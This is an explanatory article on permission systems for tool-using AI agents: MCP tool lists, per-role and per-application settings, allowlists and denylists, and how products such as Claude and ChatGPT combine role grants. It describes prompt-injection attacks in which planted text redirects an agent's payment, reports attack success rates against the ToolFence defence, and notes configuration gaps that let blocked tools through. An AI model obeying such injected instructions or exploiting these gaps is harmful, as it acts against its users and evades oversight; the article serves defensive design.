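# Tool permissions for AI agents: settings per tool, user and application, and what happens when providers change their tools

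## How an agent gets its tools, and what there is to permit

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it take actions, such as looking up a record, sending a message or changing a file. The model itself only produces text, so it acts through tools, which are named functions that another program runs when the model calls them. An organisation's tool permission system is the set of rules for which tools an agent may use, for which people and in which applications. Managing these permissions takes more than switching tools on or off, because the organisation usually doesn't write the tools itself. A provider, such as the company behind an issue tracker or a mail service, publishes them and keeps changing them after the organisation has set its permissions.

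Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for listing and calling them. In July 2026, the project's main software kits were downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the release post for MCP's current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of these tools carried out actions.

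Suppose a company connects its issue tracker, where staff record bugs and customer complaints. The tracker's server offers six tools: `search_issues`, `read_issue`, `create_issue`, `update_issue`, `delete_issue` and `export_project`. The company has two staff groups, Support and Engineering, and runs two agents, a support assistant that helps answer customers and a coding agent that works on the product's source code. Ana is an engineer who also takes support shifts, so she belongs to both groups and uses both agents.

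### From connection to call

An agent gets its tools through two programs, a client and a server. The client is the software that runs the agent, such as ChatGPT, Claude or a coding tool; it fetches the list of tools and sends the calls. (In MCP's documents, this application is the "host", and "client" means only the component that maintains the connection to one server, but the wider sense is common.) The server is the program that offers a provider's tools, and it can run on the provider's machines or on the user's own computer. A connected server is called an app in ChatGPT's settings and a connector in Claude's. Some organisations put a third program, a gateway, between the client and the server. It can remove tools from the list before the client receives it and refuse calls before they reach the server.

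To connect, someone first enters the server's address in the client and usually signs in to the provider, which then issues a credential. Earlier versions of MCP opened with a handshake. The July 2026 version dropped it, so each request now carries everything the server needs to process it. A client can send a `server/discover` request to learn what a server supports, as Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* explains, or go straight to `tools/list`.

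The server answers `tools/list` with a definition of each tool. For `create_issue` it might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "create_issue",
  "description": "Create a new issue in a project",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "project": { "type": "string" },
      "title":   { "type": "string" },
      "body":    { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["project", "title"]
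  }
}
```

A tool's name identifies it within its server, its description explains its purpose to the model, and its input schema defines the arguments it accepts. The server also specifies how long the client can reuse the list of tools, which is five minutes in the documentation's example, and the client can subscribe to notices of changes to the list. The client requests a list from every other connected server, combines the lists, and gives the model the definitions along with the conversation.

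Suppose Ana now tells the support assistant to log a customer's complaint as a bug. The model produces a short structured text that names `create_issue` and fills in a project and a title. Nothing has happened in the tracker yet. The client intercepts the text, finds the server that offers the tool, and sends it a `tools/call` request with the name and arguments. The server creates the issue and returns a result. The client passes the result to the model, which either replies to Ana or picks another tool.

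The model never acts on the tracker directly. At least two programs sit between its choice and the effect, and each can block the action. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code (as of 25 November 2026), the software enforces the permission rules, while instructions in a prompt only shape what the model tries to do. If the company writes "never delete issues" into the support assistant's instructions, a deletion becomes less likely but is still possible.

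### Four questions in one

To find out whether the support assistant can create issues, an administrator has to check at least four things separately.

| Question | Who settles it | What Ana notices when this is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model see `create_issue`? | Whoever trims the list: server, gateway or client | The assistant replies that it has no such tool |
| Does anything on the way refuse the call? | Client, gateway or server | The call comes back as an error |
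| Must a person approve it? | Client | A prompt appears, and nothing happens until she answers |
| Does the credential allow the effect? | Provider | The tracker rejects the change, although every setting in the client permits it |

Some products use one setting to control both whether an agent can see a tool and whether it can call it. In Claude's custom roles, as Anthropic described them on 3 December 2026, "Blocked" means that "Claude can't see it or call it". Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans* (7 November 2026) gives an example similar to Ana's case. An administrator allows a role to use the `search_issues` tool for Jira, an issue tracker, and blocks the other Jira tools. When a member with that role asks for a new ticket, Claude replies "I don't have a tool for that", and no error appears anywhere.

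Other products control whether a model can see a tool separately from whether it can call it. iximiuz Labs' *Securing MCP Servers and MCP Apps with Pomerium*, a lesson on one gateway, teaches a rule that applies to `tools/call` but not `tools/list`, so the model still sees a tool whose calls the gateway will refuse. Claude Code can either hide a tool or leave it visible and block certain calls, depending on how the administrator writes the rule. Denying `Bash`, the tool for running shell commands, removes it from the model's view, while denying `Bash(rm *)` leaves it visible and blocks only calls that try to delete files with the `rm` command.

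If a tool is hidden from a program, the program can still try to call it by name. Listing tools and calling them are separate requests, and the protocol has no session to link them, so a server that receives a call to `delete_issue` cannot tell whether the caller was ever shown that tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the specification, requires servers to implement their own access controls, and a well-designed gateway checks both requests.

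Conversely, an agent may be permitted to use a tool that doesn't appear in the conversation. Tool definitions take up room that the model needs for its work, and Anthropic's *Manage Claude’s tool access* (16 March 2026) describes an "On demand" mode in which Claude loads a connector only after searching for one that fits the request. MCP's maintainers want to build something similar into the protocol, according to the roadmap that Model Context Protocol (2026) updated in November. Auditors who check only the definitions loaded on a given day may therefore miss tools that the agent was free to fetch.

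Approval settings govern when an agent must ask a person before it acts. The MCP specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call. ChatGPT calls these settings "permissions", which can mislead. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* (2 December 2026) distinguishes role access, which governs who can use an app, from actions, which govern what the app can do, and from permissions, which govern when ChatGPT asks first. An administrator who opens "Permissions" and chooses the most generous level, "Allow all actions", where an app offers it, removes prompts but does not switch on any action that the workspace has switched off. A prompt is also no substitute for switching an action off, since a deletion goes ahead if Ana approves it without reading the approval card. OpenAI reduces that risk slightly by not letting members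 of a managed workspace answer a card with a lasting "Always allow", according to its *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* (August 2026).

The remaining limit comes from the credential. Claude inherits each person's permissions in the connected service, and settings in Claude can only narrow them, according to Anthropic's guide to connectors (2 December 2026). If Ana's tracker account cannot delete issues, no setting in Claude will change that. But her account very likely allows more than the company wants an agent to do in her name. As an engineer she may well delete duplicates by hand, but that does not mean the support assistant should. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization, which settles whether that caller may do a particular thing; an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a request. The inherited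 limit also disappears when a custom connector uses one shared credential for everybody, because the connector can then reach whatever that credential reaches.

Providers can write limits into a credential, usually as OAuth scopes. OpenAI treats provider approval, scopes and its own action settings as separate checks. For some actions in its Microsoft apps, an administrator of the company's Microsoft directory has to grant the permission, a ChatGPT administrator has to enable the action, and the member may have to reconnect an account. If one of the three has not completed their step, the settings the other two see still look correct.

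### Why connecting a server hands over the whole list

A client can't ask for only some of the tools in a `tools/list` request. Besides standard metadata, the request takes one optional value, which fetches the next page of a long list. The server returns every tool available to that caller, and the sample code in MCP's documentation adds every server's full list to the pool from which the model chooses. So when the company connects its tracker and does nothing else, both agents get all six tools, including `delete_issue`.

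Davies (2026), in *Per-Role Tool Catalogs for Your MCP Server*, describes the same thing with GitHub's server, where an engineer's coding agent and a support worker's chat assistant both receive the tools for deleting files and merging code. "Nobody decided that," Davies writes. The post advertises a gateway sold by Zuplo, which has a reason to emphasize the problem, but the protocol's own documents support the description. The tool lists can also be long. Rentman, whose software tracks equipment, crews and invoices, exposes 55 tools through one connector. As of May 2026, Auxilia, a small product for building agents, set every tool to "Always allow" when a user attached a server, and its documentation advised tightening the permissions on write tools before letting anyone use the agent.

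There are exceptions to this default. The specification lets a server return only the tools that the caller's credential covers, and some products modify the default. New apps generally start disabled in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu workspaces but enabled in Business workspaces (2 December 2026). A new custom role in Claude starts at "Needs approval" for every connector, but the model still receives the full list of tools (7 November 2026).

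An unneeded tool matters more to an agent than an unneeded menu item does to a person. MCP's designers meant tools to be "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them on its own, based on the context and the prompt. A delete button does no harm if Ana never presses it, but a defined `delete_issue` tool is an option every time the model picks its next step, including just after it has read a stranger's text. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an email inbox, which an agent reads for information but which can also contain an attacker's instructions. Customer complaints can contain such instructions too.

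The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *least privilege* as the principle that a system should restrict users, and processes acting for them, to the minimum access their assigned tasks need. An agent is such a process, so the support assistant should have only the tools it needs to answer customers, even if Ana is allowed to do more in the tracker by hand.

Official advice has begun to treat agents as this kind of problem. On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from five countries issued joint guidance on agents. CISA (2026), the American agency that announced it, listed privilege escalation (gaining more access than was granted) among the new risks.

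Satisfying the principle requires settings per tool, because with a single switch for the whole server, the support assistant could search issues in the tracker only if it could also delete them. The usual first step is to separate reading from writing. An Anthropic course for administrators (August 2026) does this for an invented company, Pluto, where every group gets read-only access to the shared drive and the wiki. Engineering gets write access to the ticket tracker because its staff file tickets all day, but only after the person responsible for data risk has signed off. Engineers who work on payments keep read-only access.

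Separating tools that read from tools that write addresses most, but not all, of the danger in the issue tracker. `export_project` would probably count as a read because it changes nothing in the tracker, but a single call can copy out a whole project, including customer complaints.

Pluto's arrangement already varies by group, and Davies shows how a gateway can do this with one server behind it. Support connects through an address that lists four read-only GitHub tools. Engineering's address adds tools for creating and merging pull requests (proposed code changes). Neither address lists the destructive tools. A support worker who tries the engineering address is refused before any tools load.

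Settings per application are useful when one person uses agents for different jobs. Ana uses the same account in both agents, but the coding agent has reason to update an issue when a fix is ready, while the support assistant mainly reads messages from outside the company. Auxilia stores settings for each pairing of agent and server, so two agents can have different settings for the same server. In ChatGPT, the person who builds a Workspace Agent, which colleagues can share, sets which app actions it may use and when it must ask (2 December 2026).

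Permission settings for an agent cannot replace settings for each user. Davies warns that if a gateway checks only the agent's identity, every user of that agent gets the combined access of all its users.

The company might therefore begin with a rough plan. Support may search, read and create issues, and Engineering may also update them. No agent may delete anything, and `export_project` stays unavailable until someone has considered it. This plan doesn't settle what happens when Ana, who belongs to both groups, asks the support assistant to update an issue during a support shift. Engineering may update issues but Support may not, and the company hasn't decided what the assistant itself may do.

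## What a permission record contains

The company's plan for its tracker fits in a few sentences, but software can enforce it only as data. The unit is the permission record, a stored rule with a subject (whom it covers), an object (what it covers), a value (what the subject may do with the object) and a note of who set it and when. MCP defines no format for such records, so every product has its own. A company that wants one list across all its products could use something like this, written in JSON Schema, the notation in which tools also declare their arguments:

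```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["subject", "object", "value", "set_by", "set_at"],
  "properties": {
    "subject": {
      "type": "object",
      "minProperties": 1,
      "propertyNames": {
        "enum": ["organisation", "role", "user", "application", "agent", "key"]
      }
    },
    "object": {
      "type": "object",
      "required": ["server"],
      "properties": {
        "server":    { "type": "string" },
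        "category":  { "enum": ["read", "write"] },
        "tool":      { "type": "string" },
        "digest":    { "type": "string" },
        "arguments": { "type": "object" }
      }
    },
    "value":  { "enum": ["blocked", "needs_approval", "always_allow"] },
    "set_by": { "type": "string" },
    "set_at": { "type": "string", "format": "date-time" },
    "reason": { "type": "string" }
  }
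}
```

A subject can combine fields, so a record that names both a role and an agent applies only when someone in that role uses that agent. Two of the tracker's records look like this:

```json
[
  {
    "subject": { "role": "support" },
    "object":  { "server": "tracker.example.com", "tool": "create_issue" },
    "value":   "needs_approval",
    "set_by":  "j.ortiz",
    "set_at":  "2026-12-01T09:30:00Z"
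  },
  {
    "subject": { "organisation": "example" },
    "object":  { "server": "tracker.example.com", "tool": "export_project" },
    "value":   "blocked",
    "set_by":  "j.ortiz",
    "set_at":  "2026-12-01T09:34:00Z",
    "reason":  "Not reviewed yet; one call can copy out customer complaints"
  }
]
```

If the company also wants a prompt before an agent changes anything in the tracker, the whole plan takes nine records:

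| Tool | Support | Engineering | Whole organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_issues` | always allow | always allow | no record |
| `read_issue` | always allow | always allow | no record |
| `create_issue` | needs approval | needs approval | no record |
| `update_issue` | no record | needs approval | no record |
| `delete_issue` | no record | no record | blocked |
| `export_project` | no record | no record | blocked |

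The other nine cells have no record, and the system needs an answer for those too.

### Subject, value and history

Products record the same permission in different places. In Claude, an administrator sets the connectors and tools for each custom role and assigns the role to groups, never directly to a person (Anthropic, 3 December 2026). This makes it easy to see everything a support team can do. In Zuplo's gateway, an administrator has been able to list roles and groups on each tool since July 2026, according to Zuplo's changelog (2026). The gateway compares that list with the role and group claims that identify the caller. An administrator can easily see everyone who can use a given tool, such as one that deletes issues.

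The subject can be a client or an API key instead of a person or a group. One policy for MuleSoft's gateway gives each client its own subset of tools based on its service tier, network address, request headers or claims. A nightly job that reads the tracker with an API key may not act for any person, so its record has to name the key. Permissions can also depend on the application. As of June 2026, ChatGPT's controls for custom connectors did not directly govern OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, on the command line or in a code editor, according to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026). An administrator who had blocked `delete_issue` in ChatGPT still had to deal with Codex separately.

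The permission value needs more options than on and off, because a tool can be on but subject to approval. Claude's roles use a single scale of "Blocked", "Needs approval" and "Always allow", which the schema above copies. One of Anthropic's programming libraries instead has an `enabled` field and a separate `permission_policy` field, which is set to either always allow or always ask. With two fields, an administrator can switch a tool off and back on without losing its approval setting. On the single scale, "Blocked" overwrites "Needs approval", so whoever lifts the block has to choose the setting again.

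Field names can mislead. In Anthropic's toolkit for programming agents, `allowed_tools` lists the tools that run without a prompt, but doesn't limit the agent to those tools. Anthropic warns that if a developer sets it to `["Read"]` and also picks the mode `bypassPermissions`, the agent can still use every tool, including those that edit files and run shell commands.

Many settings have no place to store a permission's history. 1MCP, a program that manages several servers at once, stores disabled tools as an array of names under each server. Its tool browser also shows how many tokens (units of text) the tools take up, so someone may have disabled a tool because it was dangerous or just to save tokens. The array doesn't record the reason, so a colleague reviewing it a year later has to guess. Claude's "View effective role" screen is more informative because it labels each permission with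 the role that granted it, but it doesn't show who wrote the rule.

Some products get the history of permission changes from version control. Administrators of [GitHub Copilot] commit their server policy to a repository, and Zuplo's gateway stores its filters in one, so the repository records the author, date and previous value for every change.

### Identifying the tool

The object of a record can range from every server to one argument of one tool. According to Anthropic's description of 7 November 2026, Claude's role editor has a row for all connectors, a row for each connector and, if the administrator chooses "Custom", a row for each tool. ChatGPT groups an app's actions into read and write, and lists the individual actions under each. A rule for a category is short, but it works as intended only if someone has sorted the tools correctly. A server can mark a tool as read-only with the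 `readOnlyHint` field, but clients are free to ignore it (Davies 2026, *Expose Only the MCP Tools You Choose*).

A rule about a single tool must identify that tool reliably. Suppose the company also connects its code host, whose server has its own `create_issue` tool. A record that stores only the tool's name would then cover both tools. Gateways that merge several servers often include the server in the tool's name, as in `github__create_pr`, an example from Aklivity's *Tool Discovery*. A stricter record also stores a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the tool's definition, which changes if any character in the definition changes.

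| What the record stores | What it confuses | What it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Tools with the same name on different servers | A new server address; any edit to the definition |
| Server and name | The approved version of a tool and a later one | Any edit that leaves the name alone |
| Server, name and digest | Versions that behave differently behind the same definition | No edit at all, not even a corrected typo |

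None of these survives a new name. The digest is the basis of pinning, which has its own costs and its own section below.

Adding the server to a permission record helps only if the record identifies it by something users can't choose. Copilot can match a server by its address, the command that starts it, or its name, but GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) describes the name as a convenience and not a security control, because users can rename servers. Claude Code has the same three options, and Anthropic notes (25 November 2026) that a user can call any server `github`. Cline, another coding agent, relies on the name for servers on the user's own machine. According to its *MCP Server Controls*, such a server can connect if the name in the user's configuration is on the company's list. A developer could therefore run an unapproved program under an approved name.

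Entries that identify a server by its address or command can also leave gaps. In Claude Code, a denylist entry that names an exact host without a port blocks only the standard port, so the same server on port 8443 still loads. An entry for a command covers the command and its arguments but not the environment variables, some of which change what the program loads when it starts.

If a listed name doesn't match the tool's actual name, an allowlist hides a tool that was meant to be available, while a denylist leaves available a tool that was meant to be blocked. Zuplo's *Capability filtering* gives the example of an allowlist that contains `create_user` when the server's tool is called `createUser`. The tool stays hidden, and someone soon complains. With a denylist, nobody has a reason to complain about the mistake, and the software may not report it either. If a developer configures a tool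 name that the server doesn't have, Anthropic's API logs a warning on its own side but returns no error, because a server's tools can be added or removed.

A rule that matches tool names by pattern can also cover tools added later. MuleSoft accepts regular expressions, so the company could block every tool whose name starts with `delete_`. That would also block a future `delete_project`, but not a `remove_issue`. Patterns are dangerous in a rule that allows tools, because they can admit tools that nobody had in mind. Zuplo's filter accepts only exact names.

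### Not set, empty and blocked

For the nine cells without a record, nobody has decided anything at that level. This differs from deciding to grant nothing, which a system usually stores as an empty list, and from deciding to block a particular tool.

Mezmo's *Breaking Changes* (2026) documents a problem caused by treating a missing list and an empty list alike. In Mezmo's software for running agents, the setting `mcp_filter` lists the MCP tools that an agent may use. Until 23 July 2026, leaving the setting out or giving it an empty list granted the agent every tool. An administrator who changed `mcp_filter = ["logs_*"]` to `mcp_filter = []` was presumably trying to remove the agent's last few tools, but instead gave it all of them. There was no direct way to give an agent no tools, so people wrote a dummy pattern such as `["__none__"]` that matched nothing.

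In Mezmo, an empty `mcp_filter` now grants no MCP tools, while an omitted one still grants all of them. This change can break configurations that relied on the old meaning, but an agent that loses its tools is easy to notice. An empty `client_tool_filter` still grants every client tool, so anyone who edits both settings has to remember that an empty list has opposite effects in them.

This kind of bug is easy to write in languages such as Python, where the test `if not tools` gives the same result for a missing list and an empty one. Zuplo, like Mezmo now, distinguishes the two. Its gateway passes everything through if there is no tool list, but hides every tool and refuses every direct call if the list is empty. Zuplo calls this the filter's most consequential rule in its documentation. Coding agents treat empty lists differently even where their settings have almost the same name. An empty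 `allowedMcpServers` in Claude Code allows only the organisation's own servers, according to Anthropic, whereas an empty `allowedMCPServers` in Cline removes the restriction on local servers.

One vendor's lists can differ among themselves. OpenAI's page for ChatGPT administrators (2 December 2026) contains three:

| List | Effect when empty |
|---|---|
| Account domains that members may connect to an app | Accounts from every domain can connect |
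| Allowed shared drives in Google Drive | ChatGPT can't reach any shared drive; personal files have a separate switch |
| Team lists in Microsoft Teams | The restrictions from those lists disappear |

OpenAI uses another domain list for custom GPTs that call outside services, and if that list is empty, none of those calls work. Each of these choices is defensible alone, but an administrator can't assume that an empty list means the same thing on every screen. The safest course is to save the empty list and test it with a request that should fail.

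A format can also prevent the ambiguity. MuleSoft's policy requires at least one rule, and `minProperties` in the schema above forbids an empty subject, which one program might read as everybody and another as nobody. When a list can't be parsed at all, GitHub Copilot fails closed by blocking servers whose policy is malformed.

An explicit block may look redundant if the system refuses unlisted tools anyway. Take `export_project`, which the company has blocked until someone reviews it. Suppose the company had simply left it off an allowlist. Agents couldn't use it today in either case. But if an administrator later changed the default to "on", `export_project` would become available along with everything else, whereas a block would still apply. Claude Code shows the difference between servers in the same way. Users can add a server that the company's allowlist lacks, unless an administrator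 has locked the list, but nothing overrides a match on the denylist. (How blocks and grants combine in general is the subject of the next section.)

### Allowlists and denylists as data

An allowlist makes available only the listed tools that the server currently offers. A denylist makes available every tool the server currently offers except those on the list. In open mode, all the server's current tools are available.

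protomcp's *Tool List Modes* describes a small library that implements all three. Its open mode also lets a developer disable single tools, which makes it the same set as a denylist. The practical difference lies in what its commands leave behind. In allowlist mode, `disable` deletes a name from A, and the list then has no trace that the tool was ever there. In blocklist mode, the same command adds the name to D, where anyone can find it. Passing an empty allowlist to `set_allowed` switches the library back to open mode, so a script that computes the list of permitted tools and finds none will expose all of them.

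Other products allow both lists at once. MainWP, which makes software for managing WordPress sites, applies the allowlist and then removes any tools on the blocklist, giving (T ∩ A) \ D. In March, however, the Go package documented in pkg.go.dev's *toollist* (2026) returned an error if a developer set both lists in one operation.

A more general structure is a default with exceptions. Anthropic's API uses it, and the support assistant's access to the tracker could look like this:

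```json
{
  "type": "mcp_toolset",
  "mcp_server_name": "issue-tracker",
  "default_config": { "enabled": false },
  "configs": {
    "search_issues": { "enabled": true },
    "read_issue":    { "enabled": true },
    "create_issue":  { "enabled": true },
    "delete_issue":  { "enabled": false }
  }
}
```

The software looks for a tool's entry in `configs` and uses the default if there is none. A default of `false` makes this an allowlist, and `true` makes it a denylist. The entry for `delete_issue` has no effect while the default is `false`, but it preserves the decision if the default later changes. The server's name has to be unique only within one agent, as Anthropic specifies for its managed agents, so a company that combines such files into one inventory should add the server's address.

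Sources disagree about which default to choose. Anthropic's documentation recommends denylisting write and destructive tools when building a read-only assistant. Davies calls the denylist a trap because it exposes every tool that the provider adds later. An allowlist and a denylist give the same result when first written, if every tool has been sorted correctly. But Davies has the better argument for an assistant that has to stay read-only, because the restriction must also cover tools that nobody has listed.

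### When the argument matters more than the tool

Even a perfect list of tools can permit too much if one tool covers many operations. Davies gives the example of the payments company Stripe, whose server has a single tool, `stripe_api_write`, for every operation that creates, changes or deletes something. The read tools are separate, so a company can limit an agent to reading by allowing only seven of the server's eleven tools. But switching tools on and off can't let an agent update a customer's address while preventing it from touching a subscription.

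A rule about arguments can fix this. OpenAI's whitepaper describes "Parameter Constraints", which let an Enterprise administrator limit the `to` field of `send_email` to approved domains, or the `repo` field of `fetch_issue` to the organisation's own repositories. ChatGPT's model receives the constraint before it acts, so it can explain the limit and suggest a request that complies. In the tracker, the company could use the `arguments` field of Support's record to restrict `create_issue` to the project for customer bugs. An injected instruction could then no longer make the assistant file a customer's details in a project that outsiders can read.

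But a standing rule can't anticipate every legitimate value. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a tool called `send_money(recipient, amount)`. A user asks an agent to pay $100 to BillPay, but an attacker has planted an instruction to pay Mallory instead in material the agent reads. Both calls use the same permitted tool and differ only in the recipient. No administrator could have listed the right recipient in advance, because it depends on what the user has just asked for.

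ToolFence therefore writes a new, temporary record for each task. A language model that sees only the user's request and a reviewed list of tools, and none of the material that an attacker could influence, produces what Li and colleagues call capabilities. The one for this payment amounts to:

```
tool:       send_money
effect:     FINANCIAL
recipient:  exact value from the user's request (BillPay)
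amount:     exact value from the user's request (100)
uses left:  1
```

Each argument has one of three bindings. It can be fixed to a value from the request or from a trusted record, as in this example. It can be derived, which means its value must appear in the output of a particular earlier call, such as reading the bill that the user pointed to. Or it can be free, if it carries no authority. Before every call, an ordinary program without a language model checks that a capability exists for the tool, that the task has reached the right stage, that each argument satisfies its binding, and that the capability has uses left. The program refuses the payment to Mallory, and it also refuses a second payment to BillPay because the first one left no uses.

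If the initial plan leaves out a step that the task turns out to need, a separate model reviews the proposed call and can issue another capability. The agent must then propose the call again and pass the same checks. Text returned by a tool can supply a value for a derived argument but can never create a capability.

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with four models on four collections of simulated attacks. They had results for 15 of the 16 combinations, because one model's runs on one collection didn't fit into its memory. ToolFence had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for it, in all 15. On AgentDojo, a standard set of office and banking tasks, attacks on the model Qwen3-max succeeded 21.2% of the time without a defence and never with ToolFence, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. Two other defences also stopped every attack in that test, but with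 one of them, CaMeL, the agent completed only 43.1% of ordinary tasks. In a timing test, an agent took almost 13 times as long with CaMeL as with no defence, and 1.63 times as long with ToolFence.

To see how much the arguments contributed, Li and colleagues removed the binding checks and left the rest in place. In a mixed set of attacks on Llama 3.3 70B, the success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%, and the agent completed hardly more of its tasks in exchange. A further experiment replayed 551 recorded situations under increasingly narrow grants and counted how many unauthorized calls got through:

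| What the grant fixes | Banking tasks | Poisoned-memory cases |
|---|---|---|
| The tool only | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| Also where the values come from | 84.5% | 79.6% |
| Also the stage of the task | 45.2% | 39.8% |
| Also the number of uses | 6.0% | 0% |

No legitimate call failed at any level. The percentages are weak evidence of how often a tool-only rule fails in practice, because Li and colleagues built many of the unauthorized calls to violate the limits on stage or number of uses. In this experiment, those two limits stopped 113 calls each, while the check on where values came from stopped 23. A rule that stores the right recipient but no count would still let an agent pay the same bill twice.

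Long attacks remain a problem. In AgentLAB, an attacker spreads instructions over many records so that the harmful step looks like a necessary part of the task. Against Qwen3-max, 29.4% of these attacks still succeeded, down from 76.3%. AgentLAB optimized the attacks in advance and then kept them fixed, so the figure doesn't measure the success of an attacker who designs around ToolFence.

The last five unauthorized calls in the replay experiment all came from one banking task. The user's own request listed the attacker's account number as belonging to a "new landlord", so the recipient matched the request exactly and ToolFence allowed the payment.

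## How settings at several levels combine into one answer

Ana belongs to both Support and Engineering, so two of the company's records can apply to the same call and disagree. The organisation may also have a policy for the tool, and Ana may have chosen a personal setting. Software must combine these into one effective permission before it can hide the tool, refuse the call or ask for approval. Products do this differently, so the same settings can leave a tool usable in one product and blocked in another.

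### Claude's rule as a formula

Claude's three values have an order: "Blocked" is the strictest, "Needs approval" comes next, and "Always allow" is the most permissive. According to Anthropic (3 December 2026), Claude looks up a tool in each of a member's roles and takes the most permissive value. It then compares that value with the organisation's policy for the tool and applies the stricter of the two. The result is the member's ceiling. Members can pick a personal setting for each tool ("Always allow", "Ask" or "Never"), but nothing above the ceiling. If min picks the stricter value and max the more permissive one, the rule is:

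```
ceiling   = min(organisation's policy, max(grants in the member's roles))
effective = min(ceiling, member's own choice)
```

Suppose the support assistant files a few duplicate bugs, and an administrator reacts by blocking `create_issue` in the Support role. The Engineering role has the tool at "Always allow", and the organisation's policy is "Needs approval". For Ana, this gives:

```
max(blocked, always allow)        = always allow
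min(needs approval, always allow) = needs approval
```

Ana can still create issues, as long as she approves each one. Her personal menu offers "Ask" and "Never" but not "Always allow". The block in the Support role has no effect on her, but it does stop colleagues whose only role is Support from creating issues.

Claude first finds each role's value for a tool, then takes the most permissive one. Within a role, a specific setting replaces a general one. An administrator sets a value for all connectors, can override it for one connector, and can then set that connector's tools one by one, so a role that blocks all connectors can still grant `search_issues`. Across roles, specificity doesn't matter. If the Support role blocks just one tool and the Engineering role has a blanket "Always allow", a user with both roles gets "Always allow" for that tool.

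In some Claude products, the minimum also includes another setting. In Claude Code, an organisation can deploy managed settings, which users can't override, and a tool runs without a prompt only if both these settings and the connector permissions allow it. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer office tasks, has a separate organisation setting for connector tools that can write. Until an owner turns it on, members must approve these tools for each task, even if the organisation's policy and every role are at "Always allow". A tool is exempt only if its connector marks it as read-only, and Anthropic notes in its setup guide (7 November 2026) that most custom connectors don't do this. The company's `search_issues` could therefore need approval in Cowork, although it changes nothing.

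"Needs approval" also depends on someone being available to approve the call. If an organisation sets a connector tool to ask and the setting reaches Claude Code, it prompts on every call, even in modes that otherwise skip prompts. In `dontAsk` mode, which never prompts, it denies the call instead (Anthropic's documentation of 25 November 2026), so an unattended job in that mode can't use the tool, just as if it were set to "Blocked".

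The role grants apply only to members whose role is set to "Custom". For members with a built-in role (User, Admin or Owner), the organisation's policy alone sets the ceiling. If Ana were an ordinary User, neither the Support block nor the Engineering grant would affect her, although she would still belong to both groups. This can happen by accident when a company manages its groups in an outside directory. If the directory maps Ana's group to "User", a custom role assigned to the same group has no effect. Administrators can also be misled if they test a restriction from their own accounts. Anthropic warns (2 December 2026) that an Owner or Admin may not see what members see.

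By contrast, a member who is set to "Custom" but belongs to no group has no grants, so everything that needs one is unavailable. In the formula, the maximum over no roles is the lowest value.

Claude shows a member the same message whether the organisation's policy, a role or both blocked a tool, so the member can't tell where the restriction came from. An administrator has to compare the organisation's policy with the member's roles to find the cause.

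### Additive roles and overriding blocks

Anthropic calls its roles additive, because each one can only add to what the others grant. Another possible rule is that any block wins, so that the Support block would stop Ana from creating issues whatever Engineering allowed. A still stricter rule would take the lowest value from all her roles. The three rules compare as follows:

| Support role | Engineering role | Organisation | Most permissive role counts | Any block wins | Strictest role counts |
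|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blocked | always allow | needs approval | needs approval | blocked | blocked |
| needs approval | always allow | always allow | always allow | always allow | needs approval |
| always allow | always allow | blocked | blocked | blocked | blocked |

Additive roles are easy to layer because adding Ana to another group can't take a tool away from her, so whoever manages that group doesn't need to know what else she does. Anthropic recommends that most organisations give everyone a base role with common features and then add small roles for particular needs.

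If any role that allows a tool overrides the roles that block it, an administrator who wants to be sure that Ana can't use the tool has to check all her roles, and check again whenever somebody edits a role or adds her to a group. If any block wins, finding one record that blocks the tool is enough, but exceptions are harder to make. A support lead who needs `create_issue` can't get it from an extra role, so the administrator has to remove the lead from the Support role or split the role in two.

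Additive roles can also undo a block by accident. Suppose an administrator creates a Claude role only to give some staff web search and leaves every connector at the default, "Needs approval". The new role also grants `create_issue` with approval, so anyone in Support who receives the role can use the tool again, unless the organisation's policy blocks it. Add-on roles should therefore set every connector they don't concern to "Blocked". This takes no access away, because under an additive rule "Blocked" only means that the role adds none. Claude helps a little by showing a warning beside a connector when other roles grant it at a different level, with links to those roles.

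ChatGPT's feature permissions work in a similar way, according to OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT*. As of late 2026, a role can set most permissions to "On", "Off" or "Default", and "Default" inherits the workspace's setting. A user has a permission if any of their roles grants it, even by inheriting it. For example, Ana may have a Support role that turns web search off and another role left at "Default". If the workspace has web search on, she can search the web. By OpenAI's definitions, a role set to "On" grants the permission even if the workspace setting is off, whereas no role in Claude can exceed the organisation's policy for a tool.

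Both companies make exceptions to additive roles where they want a guarantee. In Claude, if any of a member's roles restricts the mobile apps, the restriction applies. ChatGPT has a special type of role for people who handle sensitive data, which limits web access and other ways for information to leave. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, these limits hold even if another role grants the capability, and a workspace owner must remove the person from the role to restore access. For spending limits, Claude lets administrators choose whether the higher or lower limit applies to someone in several groups.

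Anthropic uses opposite rules for two sets of permissions. Claude Code checks its permission rules in the order deny, ask, allow, and the first match decides. A denial in any settings file therefore overrides every allow rule, however specific. If one rule denies `Bash(aws *)`, Claude Code blocks `aws s3 ls` even if another rule allows exactly that command. If Support and Engineering each gave Ana a settings file for Claude Code, Support's denial would still apply.

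However, users can install mods, which are extensions that can take part in permission decisions. If a machine has no managed settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule would otherwise block.

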